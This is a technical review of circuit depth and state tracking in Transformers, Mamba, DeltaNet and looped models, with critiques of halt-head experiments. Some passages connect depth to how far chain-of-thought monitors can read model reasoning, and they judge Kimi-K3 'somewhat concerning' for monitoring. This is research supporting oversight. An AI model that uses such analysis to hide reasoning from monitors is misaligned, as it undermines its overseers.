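The two papers are consistent with each other. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define depth by the shallowest circuit, but they derive their bound for recurrent models from a circuit that follows the recurrence token by token. That bound holds for Mamba, but it is very loose.

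*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang et al., 2026) supports this with proofs about whole classes of networks. Circuits can simulate any linear recurrent network in depth $O(\log n \log^* n)$ for a text of $n$ tokens. Here $\log^* n$ is the number of times one must take the logarithm before reaching 1, which is at most 5 for any practical length. Nonlinear recurrent networks probably need depth proportional to $\log^2 n$, even when the number of bits per value grows only as $\log n$. This is not certain because it depends on a long-standing open problem about circuits. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, $\log n$ is 16 to 20 and $\log^2 n$ is 256 to 400.

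The state of a Mamba model after 100,000 tokens is a shallow function of those tokens. It may summarise the text in a way that readers would find hard to reproduce, but it cannot hold the result of a calculation that needs 100,000 sequential steps when none of those steps appear in the text.

### Counting the levels in a model

For a standard Transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and context length $S$, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

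$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

It assumes attention over the whole context, heads of about 128 numbers and a feed-forward part four times as wide as the model. With 48 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens, the result is

$$48 \times (4 \cdot 12 + 17 + 17) = 48 \times 82 = 3{,}936$$

Sums account for 74 of the 82 levels in a layer. Three sums over about 4,096 numbers take 12 levels each, one over the feed-forward width of 16,384 takes 14, one over the 128 entries of a head takes 7, and one over the tokens takes 17. Doubling the context adds one level per layer, or 48 levels across the model, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles the total.

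Absolute depths depend on which operations count as one step, so only ratios between depths calculated with the same method mean much. Sheffield and colleagues count any function of two 32-bit numbers as one operation, which gives Gemma 3 1B, a small Transformer from Google, a depth of 1,954. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use stricter rules and get 4,490 for the same model at the same context length.

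The Redwood paper also defines which tokens count as readable. Pre-training must have given the tokens their human meaning, and the developer must not have added outputs of another kind or changed the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. Tokens still count as readable even if later reinforcement learning garbles the reasoning text. Developers can therefore work out the depth before training, but a low depth does not guarantee that anyone can follow the text.

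Models that pass vectors back to themselves without writing tokens have much greater depth. If the 48-layer model fed its final vector back into its first layer 1,000 times before writing anything, its depth would be about 3.9 million. By this measure, Mamba is much closer to an ordinary Transformer, though its recurrent state may look similar to this kind of feedback.

### DeltaNet layers and Kimi-K3

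Layers that use the delta rule are also linear in their state, so the parallel scan works for them too. However, their updates multiply the state by a matrix $M_t$ instead of a separate number for each entry. Merging two of them gives

$$(M_1, W_1)\ \text{then}\ (M_2, W_2) = (M_2 M_1,\; M_2 W_1 + W_2)$$

where $W_t$ is the newly written content. Each entry of a product of two 128 × 128 matrices is a sum of 128 terms, so a round takes about 9 levels where Mamba needs 2. Seventeen rounds then take about 150 levels, nearly twice the total for a whole layer of the Transformer above. Sheffield and colleagues likewise describe the overhead as larger than Mamba's, though not by much, and as a power of the logarithm of the text length.

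Their main example is Kimi-K3, an open-weight Chinese model that uses a delta-rule layer called Kimi Delta Attention. The model has significantly more depth per layer than standard Transformers. They say the depth of open models has hardly grown since GPT-4, with Kimi-K3 as the one recent exception, but no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 levels on their measure. They call Kimi-K3 "somewhat concerning" for monitoring, though probably less so than a model that reached the same depth by stacking more layers.

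That qualification is needed because levels differ in how much work they can do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has a high level count, although it has no DeltaNet layers. Each of its 61 layers runs two iterative normalisations of about 100 levels each, for a total of about 12,200. But each normalisation works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it could not carry any hidden reasoning. The extra levels in a DeltaNet layer, by contrast, update a learned memory, and whether they help depends on what the update rule can compute.

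### What a diagonal update cannot track

Suppose five numbered balls lie under five cups, and a text lists a long series of swaps. To track the balls, a reader only has to remember which of the 120 possible arrangements is current. This takes 7 bits, far less than any SSM state can hold. But Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that neither Mamba nor a Transformer can solve this problem for arbitrarily long texts.

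The problem is hard because the order of the swaps matters. If ball 1 is under the first cup, swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2 and then those in positions 2 and 3 moves the ball to position 3. The same swaps in the opposite order move it to position 2. Mamba's update multiplies each number in the state by its own factor, and multiplying by 0.5 and then 0.9 has the same effect as multiplying by 0.9 and then 0.5. Inputs and later layers can make the result depend partly on order, but not enough to solve this problem.

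The proof compares two circuit classes. TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve when each gate can take any number of inputs and check whether enough of them are 1. NC¹ allows depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length, but each gate takes only two inputs. A diagonal recurrence only requires multiplying long lists of ordinary numbers, which TC⁰ circuits can do, so Mamba falls within TC⁰. Earlier work had shown the same for Transformers. Tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹.

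The theorem assumes that the number of layers is fixed, that the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the text length, and that TC⁰ differs from NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe the third assumption, but nobody has proved it.

The theorem also concerns texts of unlimited length. It implies that the number of layers has to grow with the length of the text, and trained Transformers and Mamba models did need more layers for longer sequences. But it doesn't show that a 48-layer model must fail on texts of the length it is likely to be given. Swaps can be merged in pairs, as in the parallel scan, so a list of 131,072 swaps needs 17 rounds of merging. If a Transformer could do each round in two layers, 34 layers would be enough.

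### Updates that can flip, rotate and swap

Parity, the odd-or-even task that Noon used, is even simpler, and a single state number $h$ can track it. When the network reads a 1, it replaces $h$ with $1 - h$, and when it reads a 0, it leaves $h$ unchanged. If $h$ starts at 0, it switches between 0 and 1 with each 1 the network reads. In the scan's notation, these two updates are $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$.

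Mamba's factors lie between 0 and 1, so it cannot use $-1$. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proves that no linear RNN can compute parity if the eigenvalues of its update matrices are all real and at least zero. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales vectors in a particular direction. Under this condition, the state either settles or grows in one direction over a long run of ones. At finite precision, it eventually stops changing detectably, like the decaying step counter, while the correct answer keeps alternating. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and finite precision, and requires the network to work at every length, but it does not rely on any unproved conjecture.

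Counting modulo 3 requires more than a sign flip, which has only two phases. Grazzi and colleagues proved that for any modulus that is not a power of two, some product of update matrices must have a complex eigenvalue, which corresponds to a rotation like that of the modulo-30 step counter.

For the delta rule, they propose a very small change. In its factor $I - \beta k k^{\top}$, they let $\beta$ go up to 2 instead of 1. With $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the old and new upper limits give

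$$\beta = 1:\ \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \beta = 2:\ \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix averages two entries and loses the difference between them, while the second swaps them and preserves both values. A single delta-rule layer with this extension can follow the five balls exactly if each token describes one swap. A token that describes a rearrangement of all five at once may need four swaps, which a single update cannot perform.

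*DeltaProduct* (2025) removes that restriction by applying several delta-rule updates for each token. Grazzi and colleagues had already proved that products of enough delta-rule update matrices can track any system with finitely many states. The number of layers in their general construction may grow exponentially with the number of states, so the proof shows what is possible in principle but not how to design a practical model.

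Mamba-3 instead rotates its state by an angle that depends on the token. Lahoti and colleagues describe it as the first modern recurrent model with complex-valued updates, which designers had dropped because they did not seem to help with language. The dependence on the token is essential for parity. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) notes that older SSMs with negative eigenvalues but constant updates also fail at the task, since they cannot flip the state on a 1 and hold it on a 0. In *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026), Mamba-3 solved parity only when its rotations could vary with the input. But rotations in a plane give the same result in any order, so the argument about the five balls probably applies to Mamba-3 too.

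*Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ebrahimi and Memisevic, 2025) places these designs in a broader family in which the input and the state multiply each other. Restricting how the state's entries can mix produces a hierarchy of tracking tasks, with Mamba at the simplest level. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues place DeltaNet near the top of what linear updates can achieve. They show that four DeltaNet layers can multiply a long list of 3 × 3 integer matrices, assuming the arithmetic uses exact fractions whose length may grow with the text.

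Most released hybrids do not use the extended range. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the delta-rule layers of Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 all keep $\beta$ below 1. The strongest theorems about recurrent state therefore do not apply to several of the best-known models that use it. The Olmo Hybrid model, which has 7 billion parameters, does use the extended range.

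### Shorter scratchpads in hybrids

A hybrid model can both keep a running result and recall earlier input exactly. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues use a task that resembles running a short program. The input contains a long list of bits, five variables pointing to positions in the list, and a series of swaps between the variables. The model must output the bit that the first variable points to after the swaps. Delta-rule layers with the extended range can follow the swaps, and attention can then retrieve the bit. A pure Transformer cannot follow swap sequences of every length, assuming again that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, and a purely recurrent model does not have enough memory to store the list.

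In *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, Steifer (2026) asks how much text each kind of model must write before it answers. The model reads $n$ bits and then a position $j$ and must report whether bit $j$ differs from the parity of the whole string. For the string 1011 and position 2, the parity is 1 and the second bit is 0, so the answer is yes.

A model with one delta-rule layer and two attention layers can answer immediately. The delta-rule layer tracks the parity, the first attention layer finds the requested position, and the second retrieves the bit at that position. A pure attention model with a fixed number of layers must write a scratchpad whose length grows at least as fast as some power of the input length. A pure delta-rule model needs at least $n - 1$ bits of state, however long its scratchpad is, because it reads the whole string before it sees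 the question.

These results don't rely on any unproved conjecture, but they assume that all stored values have the same precision at every text length. At fixed precision, attention can give non-zero weight to only a bounded number of tokens, so it cannot take all the bits of a long text into account at once. Under other assumptions, Transformers can compute parity without writing anything. Steifer cites a construction that does so with position encodings that grow with the text.

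Both lower bounds are also weak at practical sizes. The exponent in the attention bound shrinks as the network gets deeper. If it were one tenth, a million-token input would require only about four scratchpad tokens, up to a constant factor. In the recurrent model, a single 128 × 128 state with 16 bits per number holds 262,144 bits, so the theorem rules the model out only for very long strings.

The hybrid's recurrent layer keeps $\beta$ below 1, as Qwen's does, which seems to conflict with the parity theorem of Grazzi and colleagues. Steifer avoids this conflict by writing each bit as two tokens and relying on rounding. To hold a value, the layer multiplies the smallest number it can store by three quarters, and rounding restores the original number. The rounded update is no longer linear, so the theorem does not apply. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce and preserve such a fragile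 mechanism. With negative eigenvalues, the hybrid would not need the two-token encoding or the rounding.

### Hold, write out or recompute

A Transformer that cannot hold a running result can write it into the text, so that each new step only requires looking up the last result and updating it once. Alternatively, it can recompute the result from its cache at every token, as far as its layers allow. The table lists the cases covered by theorems.

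| Running result | Recurrent update that can hold it | Limit on a fixed-depth Transformer that writes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or even count | Sign flip or rotation | Impossible at constant precision, possible under some other assumptions |
| Arrangement of five objects after many swaps | One extended delta-rule update per swap | Impossible at every length if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Product of many 3 × 3 matrices | Four DeltaNet layers | Impossible at every length if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
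| List entry chosen by a variable after many swaps | Extended delta rule plus attention | Impossible at every length if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |

Mamba and Mamba-2 fall in the same class as the Transformer in every row of the table, and at finite precision they cannot track even the parity of a long string. A fixed-size state is therefore not enough to make a model's internals a better record of a calculation than a Transformer's. The update must also be able to flip, rotate or swap what the state stores.

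These are running results rather than measures of progress, but one quantity can be both. Suppose a model reads a series of swaps and must signal completion if ball 1 is back under the first cup after the last swap. Doing this correctly requires solving the five-ball problem. If a model cannot track the arrangement at some length, it cannot have an exact completion signal at that length, whatever a probe finds on shorter texts. Noon's parity strings are far too short to reach any such limit, and the models write out their working.

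In theory, a hybrid with a suitable update rule can keep more of its computation in the state and write less of it in the text. Whether released hybrids do this when they reason is an empirical question, because they may have learned from human text to write down steps they could leave unwritten.

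## Experiment: training matched models to signal when they are done

In theory, both architectures can store an estimate of the remaining work, so any difference between them must come from what they learn to store during training. Noon trained an SSM and a Transformer of the same size on the same texts, giving each an extra output to signal completion. After comparing what happened inside the two models, Noon concluded that only the SSM tracks its own progress.

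### Noon's six groups of models

All the models have about 5 million parameters, six layers and a width of 512. The SSMs use a simplified Mamba architecture, and the Transformers have eight attention heads. Each model also has an extra output, the halt head, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

The main task is to compute the parity of strings of 2 to 8 bits. Each training text consists of the string, the steps that combine its bits one at a time, the result and a final halt marker. For the string 1101, the steps are 1^1=0, 0^0=0 and 0^1=1, where ^ gives 1 if its two inputs differ. Every character is a token. In a second task, the models sort three to eight letters by bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. The training texts for this task also include the steps.

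The training loss has three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{ce}} + \alpha \sum_t E(x_t) + \beta L_{\text{halt}}$$

$L_{\text{ce}}$ is the usual error in predicting the next token. $E(x_t)$ is an "energy" penalty, the same for every token, meant to reward brevity. $L_{\text{halt}}$ penalises the halt head when it is wrong about whether the model already has enough information to answer. For each architecture, Noon trained one group with the prediction loss alone, one with the energy term ($\alpha = 0.05$) and one with the halt term ($\beta = 0.10$).

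The table gives the average correlation between halt confidence and the entropy of each model's internal numbers, over 791 parity texts. A negative value means confidence rises as entropy falls. Halt F1 combines the share of halt signals that were correct with the share of true stopping points the model detected.

| Architecture and training | Halt F1 | Correlation, full-width vector | Correlation, recurrent state |
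|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, prediction only | 48.1% | −0.074 | – |
| Transformer, energy term | 98.8% | −0.172 | – |
| Transformer, halt term | 99.8% | −0.111 | – |
| SSM, prediction only | 0.0% | +0.267 | −0.759 |
| SSM, energy term | 99.2% | −0.659 | −0.725 |
| SSM, halt term | 98.7% | −0.734 | −0.836 |

In the SSM with the halt term, halt confidence also rose two tokens before state entropy fell. Noon interprets this as anticipation, which he calls "architectural proprioception" after the body's sense of its own position. In his view, the SSM's halt head tracks the progress of the recurrent state, whereas the Transformer's head responds only to surface cues such as the word "Result:", which always precedes the answer. He explains the difference with the compression argument, which is a poor fit for a task this small.

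The Transformers signaled when they were done just as well as the SSMs, with a best halt F1 of 99.8% against 99.2%. Noon's argument therefore depends on how the two architectures produce the signal, and the evidence is the correlation and a transfer test.

### A strong correlation without a halt signal

The SSM trained on prediction alone is the strongest evidence against this reading. Its halt head was untrained and its halt F1 was zero, yet its recurrent state still gave a correlation of −0.759, and the correlation exceeded 0.3 in magnitude in every test text. A model that cannot signal completion can therefore produce most of the headline correlation of −0.836.

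A shared trend would explain this. Two quantities that both drift steadily through a text will correlate strongly even if neither has anything to do with where the text ends. For example, over 60 tokens, a token's position and the logarithm of that position correlate at about 0.9. A recurrent state that starts at zero and accumulates input will probably drift somewhat in this way, and so will a random readout from the same network. Noon did not do the obvious check of subtracting the effect of position.

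Noon's comparison of the two tasks gives a different figure, −0.290, for what appears to be the same group on parity. With that figure, the correlation strengthens with each change in the training terms, from −0.290 to −0.725 to −0.836. With −0.759 instead, the energy term makes the correlation slightly weaker and the halt term makes it slightly stronger. Noon also reports that the result reproduces to four decimal places across random seeds. Networks that start from different random weights normally differ by much more than that, so the seeds may not have changed the training runs as intended.

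The paper does not define state entropy. A list of real numbers has no entropy until we convert it into probabilities, and the result depends on how we do so. Suppose a state with the entries (2, 1, 0) doubles to (4, 2, 0). The entropy falls from 1.20 to 0.64 bits if we compute the probabilities with a softmax, but stays at 0.92 bits if we divide each entry by the total. Under the softmax definition, an "entropy collapse" could simply mean that the numbers in the state had grown.

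The SSM's −0.836 has no Transformer equivalent because Noon did not measure the Transformer's KV cache. The fairest comparison in the data uses the full-width vector in both architectures. For models trained with the halt term, the correlation is −0.734 in the SSM and −0.111 in the Transformer, a large gap. In the SSM, the correlation changed from positive to strongly negative when the halt head worked, so the trained signal seems to accompany a change in the vector's spread. But a Transformer could represent completion along a single direction without changing the spread of all 512 numbers, so a low correlation with entropy does not rule out a readable progress signal. The halt F1 of 99.8% shows that some readable signal for the stopping point was present.

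### Sorting and transfer to new tasks

On sorting, the correlation was weaker. It was −0.450 in an SSM trained with the halt term, +0.092 with the energy term and +0.317 with prediction alone. Only direct training of the halt head produced the negative sign that Noon calls universal. The two-token lead reappeared, but the model trained on prediction alone had a four-token lead, so a lead does not require a halt signal either.

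Noon also tested a parity-trained SSM on sorting without further training. The correlation was −0.713, which he interprets as immediate transfer. It was −0.623 after training on 500 sorting examples, and −0.450 in a model trained on sorting from the start. If the correlation measured a sense of progress, it should have been weakest in the model with no training on sorting. It was strongest there, which suggests that it measures something else, perhaps the general drift of the state.

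The transfer test compares the two architectures more directly. Noon froze the halt heads of parity models and moved the models to multi-step arithmetic. Before any training on arithmetic, the Transformers had an average halt F1 of 69.3% and the SSMs 64.2%. After fine-tuning, the SSMs reached 94.5% and the Transformers 86.4%. Noon treats the later result as evidence that SSMs have a general sense of completion.

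The earlier result is the better test of whether the signal carries over to the new task. Transformers scored slightly higher on it, but there were only two groups per architecture. Fine-tuning didn't change the halt head but did change the layers that feed it, so the final scores show how well each network learned to use the fixed head on the new task. SSMs may be better at learning this, but that doesn't show that the parity model already had a general progress signal.

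SSMs generalised better to longer parity strings. Two of the SSM groups kept 100% accuracy on strings of 9 and 10 bits, while two Transformer groups fell to about 50% at 9 bits, which is no better than guessing. One of these SSM groups was trained on prediction alone, so the advantage is in calculating parity and does not depend on a working halt signal.

### A cost that cannot teach brevity

Noon credits the energy term with producing the signal in SSMs without any explicit halt supervision. As he writes the term, it probably could not have done so. Under teacher forcing, the model trains on texts whose length is already fixed. If each token costs 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, a text of 66 characters adds 3.3 to the loss whatever the weights are:

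$$\nabla_\theta \Big(\alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} 1\Big) = \nabla_\theta\,(\alpha T) = 0$$

A constant has no gradient, so it does not affect training. The groups with the energy term should therefore have trained like the groups with prediction alone, but their halt F1 was about 99%, compared with 48% and zero for the prediction-only groups. Something else must have trained their halt heads. Perhaps $\beta$ was not zero in these groups, since the full loss includes the halt term, or perhaps the code computed a loss term that depended on the halt head's output. Either way, the experiment does not show that pressure for brevity created the signal.

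A penalty per step can work if the model's outputs determine how many steps it takes. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced this approach, with a halting unit that sets the number of internal updates for each input and a time penalty that favours fewer updates. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) applies it to the layers of image networks. Each layer produces a halting score, and computation stops when the scores add up to nearly 1. The penalty is the number of layers used plus a remainder, which is 1 minus the sum of the scores from all layers before the last one used. With scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the network stops after three layers with a penalty of 3.2. Raising the first score to 0.4 lowers the penalty to 3.1, so the penalty provides a gradient for adjusting the scores even when the number of layers stays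 the same.

The equivalent for a language model is to let it write its own text during training and reward shorter solutions. Dräger trained small recurrent networks to stop with an ordinary end token, so a separate halt head isn't essential.

### The text already gives the position away

In the parity task, a string of $n$ bits always produces a text of $7n + 10$ characters, counting the halt marker as one. Once a model has read the string, the number of characters still to come is therefore fixed at every position. A rule that counts the bits and then the characters would halt perfectly without doing any of the calculation. The fixed word "Result:" also signals the approaching end seven characters before the answer.

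Noon suggests that Transformers rely on such cues, but the same cues are available to the SSMs, and the experiment doesn't show that the SSMs ignore them. A count of characters held in the recurrent state would be an internal signal, but it would track position in a template and might be useless on a problem of unpredictable length. The test set makes it harder to rule out that the SSMs use these cues, because only 508 strings are possible. The 8,000 training texts therefore repeat many of them, and unless Noon kept some strings aside, nearly all of his 1,000 test strings also occurred in training.

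The signal was much less reliable when the models wrote their own text, so a halt F1 near 99% on correct text evidently doesn't guarantee a usable stopping signal in generation. In ordinary generation, all six groups gave the right parity in 88% to 90% of cases. In a later analysis, the halt head often fired before the model had reached the correct answer. Overall accuracy was 51.7%, where guessing a parity bit gives 50%, apparently because the head was deciding when to stop. Noon trained another head to detect and block these false alarms, which raised accuracy to 73.6%.

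### What a fair repeat would measure

A fair repeat of the experiment would need problems that look equally long but take different numbers of steps, such as searching a list until the first match. The written steps would contain no word that marks the end. The comparison would include only texts at the same token position, so that position could not explain the result.

Researchers should predict the number of remaining steps directly instead of measuring a correlation with entropy. They could fit the same linear probe to the residual stream of both architectures at matching depths, then to the SSM's recurrent state and to a fixed-size selection of the Transformer's keys and values. They would need to control for the number of inputs to each probe. Comparisons with an untrained halt head and a position baseline would show how much of any result appears without halt training or follows from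 position alone.

The models would also have to generate their own intermediate steps, with the halt head controlling when they stop, and each group would need several independently trained models. The experimenter could then replace part of the state or cache with values from a run that is closer to finishing and check whether the model stops earlier. If it does, that would be much stronger evidence for Noon's reading than a correlation.

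### Halt heads in looped Transformers

Looped Transformers, which send each token through the same block of layers several times before predicting the next one, provide more evidence on halt heads. A halt head on such a model determines how many passes each token gets, not how many tokens the model generates, so it does not estimate how much of a chain of thought remains. But researchers can use it to test whether acting on the signal works better than giving every token the same number of passes, which Noon's experiment does not test.

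In one case, each pass corresponds to a step in the task. *PAR* adapts a pretrained Transformer with half a billion parameters to follow five items as they move between boxes, one move per pass. At pass $k$, the models are trained to predict the arrangement after $k$ moves and whether the work is finished. They trained on at most 32 moves, but at 512 moves they tracked all five items correctly in 92.9% of cases when their own outputs determined when to stop, and in 93.2% when the experimenters supplied the exact number of moves. Because the answer degrades soon after the last move, no single fixed number of passes could have worked for problems of different lengths.

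To stop correctly, the model had to relate the number of passes it had made to the number of moves in the prompt. This shows that a Transformer can develop a completion signal that reflects the state of the work. But the result depended on labels for every intermediate step, and looping gives the model a recurrence that ordinary Transformers lack. Results also varied across six training runs, with a standard deviation of about 16 points.

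### Learned gates against simple rules

Without such labels, learned halting has performed worse. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) trained small models to do modular arithmetic with up to ten operations in at most six passes. Some had a halt head (or gate) trained along with the rest of the model, while others had no gate and were trained with a fixed weight on the prediction after each pass.

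The models without a gate did better, even with a fixed number of passes. They reached 95% accuracy at 2.5 passes on average, while the gated models needed 2.8 with a linear gate and 3.6 with a larger one. A simple rule, stopping when the model's best answer was far enough ahead of the runner-up, reached 95% at 1.4 passes and 99% at about 1.6.

The gates were complex enough to recognise a good stopping point. When Popescu and colleagues froze a model that had trained without a gate and then fitted one, the gate worked well. Fitting a new gate to a frozen model that had trained with one brought no improvement. During joint training, the gate also sets how much each pass contributes to the loss, and this seems to have produced worse intermediate states. The model's predictions already contained the information needed to decide when to stop, and joint training partly degraded it.

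Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, found something similar in ordinary language modelling. Stopping each token when its successive outputs settled took an average of 4.94 passes and gave the same quality as running eight passes for every token. A network trained to predict the required depth saved nothing. These results come from a single training run of a model with about 135 million parameters, so they add only modest support.

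On released models, learned gates perform closer to the simple rules. Ouro is a family of looped language models that make up to four passes per token and have a gate trained to choose when to stop. Popescu and colleagues compared that gate with the best simple rule for each of two Ouro models on six benchmarks. The rule was more accurate in five of the twelve comparisons and used fewer passes in seven, but did both in only three. Most differences in accuracy were small. Because the gate was trained specifically for this task, merely matching an off-the-shelf confidence rule is a weak result.

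### Does a halt head beat a fixed number of passes?

*Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (Mishra, Padres and colleagues, 2026) found that Ouro's gate hardly distinguishes between tokens. Most tokens exit after two or three passes, depending on the threshold, and most exit at the same pass as the token before them. The paper attributes this to a training penalty that pushes every token, easy or hard, towards the same distribution of stopping times. The gate therefore has much the same effect as running the model for a smaller, fixed number of passes.

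The gate still has some value when the model writes out its answers. On four benchmarks of this kind, the 1.4-billion-parameter model averaged 60.5% accuracy with a fixed three passes, and 62.9% with the gate applied during writing, at an average of 3.05 passes. Part of that gain may come from the prompt, which received all four passes in the gated runs. When the gate was applied to the prompt as well, the score was 62.4% at 3.21 passes. On multiple-choice tests, which involve no written answer, the gate gave no advantage over three fixed passes.

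Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, ran a more controlled comparison using models with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters and up to eight passes. One type of head was trained on a blend of the states from all eight passes. On average, these heads predicted that tokens needed fewer than four passes, but the models ran 7.6 to 7.9 passes per token.

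The discrepancy comes from the stopping rule, which ends computation only once the accumulated probability of stopping reaches 90%. Suppose a head gives an average of 3.7 passes but puts 18% of its probability on the eighth and last pass. The total after pass seven is only 82%, so the model runs all eight passes for that token. Stopping earlier made the predictions worse because training had never scored the state after any single pass on its own.

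Another type of head was trained on a separate prediction from every pass, with a strong penalty for stopping late. It used about three passes and beat a model without a head at the same average depth by roughly 0.02 bits per byte of text. For comparison, the smallest and largest models differed by 0.24. Wu and colleagues then shuffled the chosen numbers of passes among the tokens, which kept the average the same but meant that a token's depth was no longer chosen for that token. In the smallest model, this removed about two-fifths of the lead. So the head identified tokens that needed more passes, but most of its advantage came from training the model to predict well with few passes in general.

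Even this small lead mostly disappeared in batches. A server processes many texts at once, and the batch keeps running until the token that needs the most passes is done. With 32 texts per batch and a model of 370 million parameters, tokens stopped after 2.8 passes on average, but batches ran for an average of 4.4. A model without a halt head was almost as good at 4.4 passes. The halt head also did not beat a model trained from the start to use about three passes every time. In this study, the halt head carried some information about difficulty but gave almost no practical gain over a well-chosen fixed number of passes.

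### A probe that predicts when more passes will hurt

Aviss (2026), in *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, obtained a larger gain by setting the number of passes once per answer. The model is a 27-billion-parameter Transformer with an added recurrent connection between neighbouring tokens, and it can make one to four passes per token. On 198 difficult science questions, giving every token more passes lowered accuracy from 55.1% at one pass to 42.9% at four. Aviss therefore trained a probe on the first generated token to predict whether one more pass per token throughout the answer would make a correct answer wrong.

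Accuracy was 59.1% when the probe chose the depth and 51.0% with one pass. Another one-pass run, which differed only in how the software batched the questions, scored 55.1%, so the gain over a fixed depth is about 4 to 8 points. A more serious problem is that Aviss scored the probe on the same questions that had supplied its training labels. When she held out one question at a time, the probe caught only 29 of the 48 cases in which the model needed to stop. Each of the 19 misses could turn a correct answer into a wrong one, which might cancel the probe's gain of 16 questions.

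A simpler probe identified 39 of the 48, but it used 107 coordinates that Aviss had selected using all the questions, including the ones she later left out. The result suggests that an early state contains some information about whether the answer will be correct. This is closer to a forecast of correctness than to a measure of progress, because a model can have many passes left even when those passes would make its answer wrong.

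### The same gate on a looped Mamba

Halt heads also work on looped SSMs, but the difference in memory affects what happens when a token stops early. Each pass of a looped Transformer uses keys and values from every earlier token, and a token that has stopped doesn't compute them for later passes. Mishra and colleagues reuse that token's last available keys and values instead. This worked on Ouro without retraining and cut computation and cache memory by up to 30% at about the same accuracy.

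An SSM puts each token's contribution into a running state, so it has no separate entry to reuse. Yu, Matsuo and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, put Ouro's type of gate on a looped Mamba. They first ran every pass and used the gate only to choose which pass to take the prediction from, which gave better accuracy than a fixed depth but saved no computation. When they let tokens skip the later passes, the state at those depths missed those tokens' updates, and prediction error rose sharply. After further training with these updates missing, the model made about half the passes and kept its prediction error within a few percent of the full computation.

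## Experiment: how small recurrent networks time their own stopping

Most language models have no halt head and stop by producing an end-of-sequence token, which training treats like any other token. Dräger studied how recurrent networks time this token when copying eight symbols two, three or four times. He trained five nonlinear recurrent networks and five linear SSMs, each with one layer and a state of 128 numbers. While writing, a network can keep the instruction only in its state. All ten networks stopped at the right step on every test sequence.

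### Stopping as a hitting time

The output layer multiplies the state $h$ by a vector $w_v$ to get the score of token $v$. The end token beats that token when

$$(w_{\text{end}} - w_v) \cdot h > 0$$

Each of the sixteen possible symbols has one such condition. The states that meet all sixteen conditions form a region with flat sides, and the network stops when its state first enters this region. The state should enter after 16 updates when the instruction is for two copies, and after 32 when it is for four.

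The difference between the end token's score and the highest score among the other tokens shows only whether the state is inside the region where the end token scores highest. The difference can be negative with one step left or with thirty. To find what determines when the state enters the region, Dräger ran each network twice on the same symbols with different instructions and subtracted one state from the other. The two runs are identical until the instruction arrives, so any later difference comes from the count.

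### A shared countdown in the nonlinear networks

The nonlinear network multiplies its state by a matrix and then applies the tanh function, which squeezes every number to between −1 and 1. If its state is a countdown, a run that has finished two of four copies should have the same state as a run that has finished one of three, since both have two copies left.

States with the same symbols and the same number of remaining steps nearly merged. On average, they were 0.165 times as far apart as states that differed by one copy. The merging was uneven, and the ratio was 0.862 for the worst combination of count and position.

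Merged states cannot record elapsed steps or the fraction completed, because the two runs differ in both. The network keeps the number of steps remaining and largely discards the number taken. Calculating the fraction requires counting the output tokens and combining that count with the number of steps remaining.

The countdown is also fairly easy to read from the network's state. The symbol the network is currently writing dominates the state, so Dräger first subtracted the average state for each symbol. A linear readout from the two main components of what was left then predicted the remaining steps with an $R^2$ between 0.73 and 0.98 across the five networks. Position explains part of this accuracy, since predicting the average remaining steps at each position would give an $R^2$ of 0.53 if every step of every run counts equally.

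The editing experiment used a linear map to compute, from the current state, the change to add to it. With this edit, 94.4% of outputs were fully correct and one copy shorter. Most of the change is the same for all symbols. Adding only the average change for the given count and position in the run produced a fully correct output in 72.8% of cases. When Dräger fitted the map to target states from the wrong sequences, no output was fully correct, and the copied symbols were correct about as often as expected by chance. Because the edit acts on the whole state, it doesn't isolate a separate counter.

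Tanh is part of the timing mechanism. At each step the matrix enlarges the difference between two runs, and tanh then shrinks it by a different factor in each unit. Dräger recalculated the differences with altered factors and added them back to one of the runs. None of these reconstructed runs gave the right output without shrinking, but 85.9% did when Dräger used each unit's average factor for each step, so the shrinking follows roughly the same schedule whatever the network is copying.

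Such networks can also learn solutions other than a shared countdown. In a second group, trained on one to six copies, four of the five networks solved the task. Two of those four were organised like the main group, but in the other two the state still depended substantially on the original instruction when many copies remained.

### Phase coding in the linear state-space model

The linear SSM updates its state by $h_t = A h_{t-1} + W_x x_t$, where $A$ is fixed after training. The matrix divides the 128 state numbers into 64 pairs. Each pair is a point in a plane, and every update rotates that point by a fixed angle and rescales its distance from the centre. If $c_J$ and $c_K$ are the instructions for $J$ and $K$ copies, the difference between the two runs after $u$ output steps is

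$$A^u\, W_x (c_J - c_K)$$

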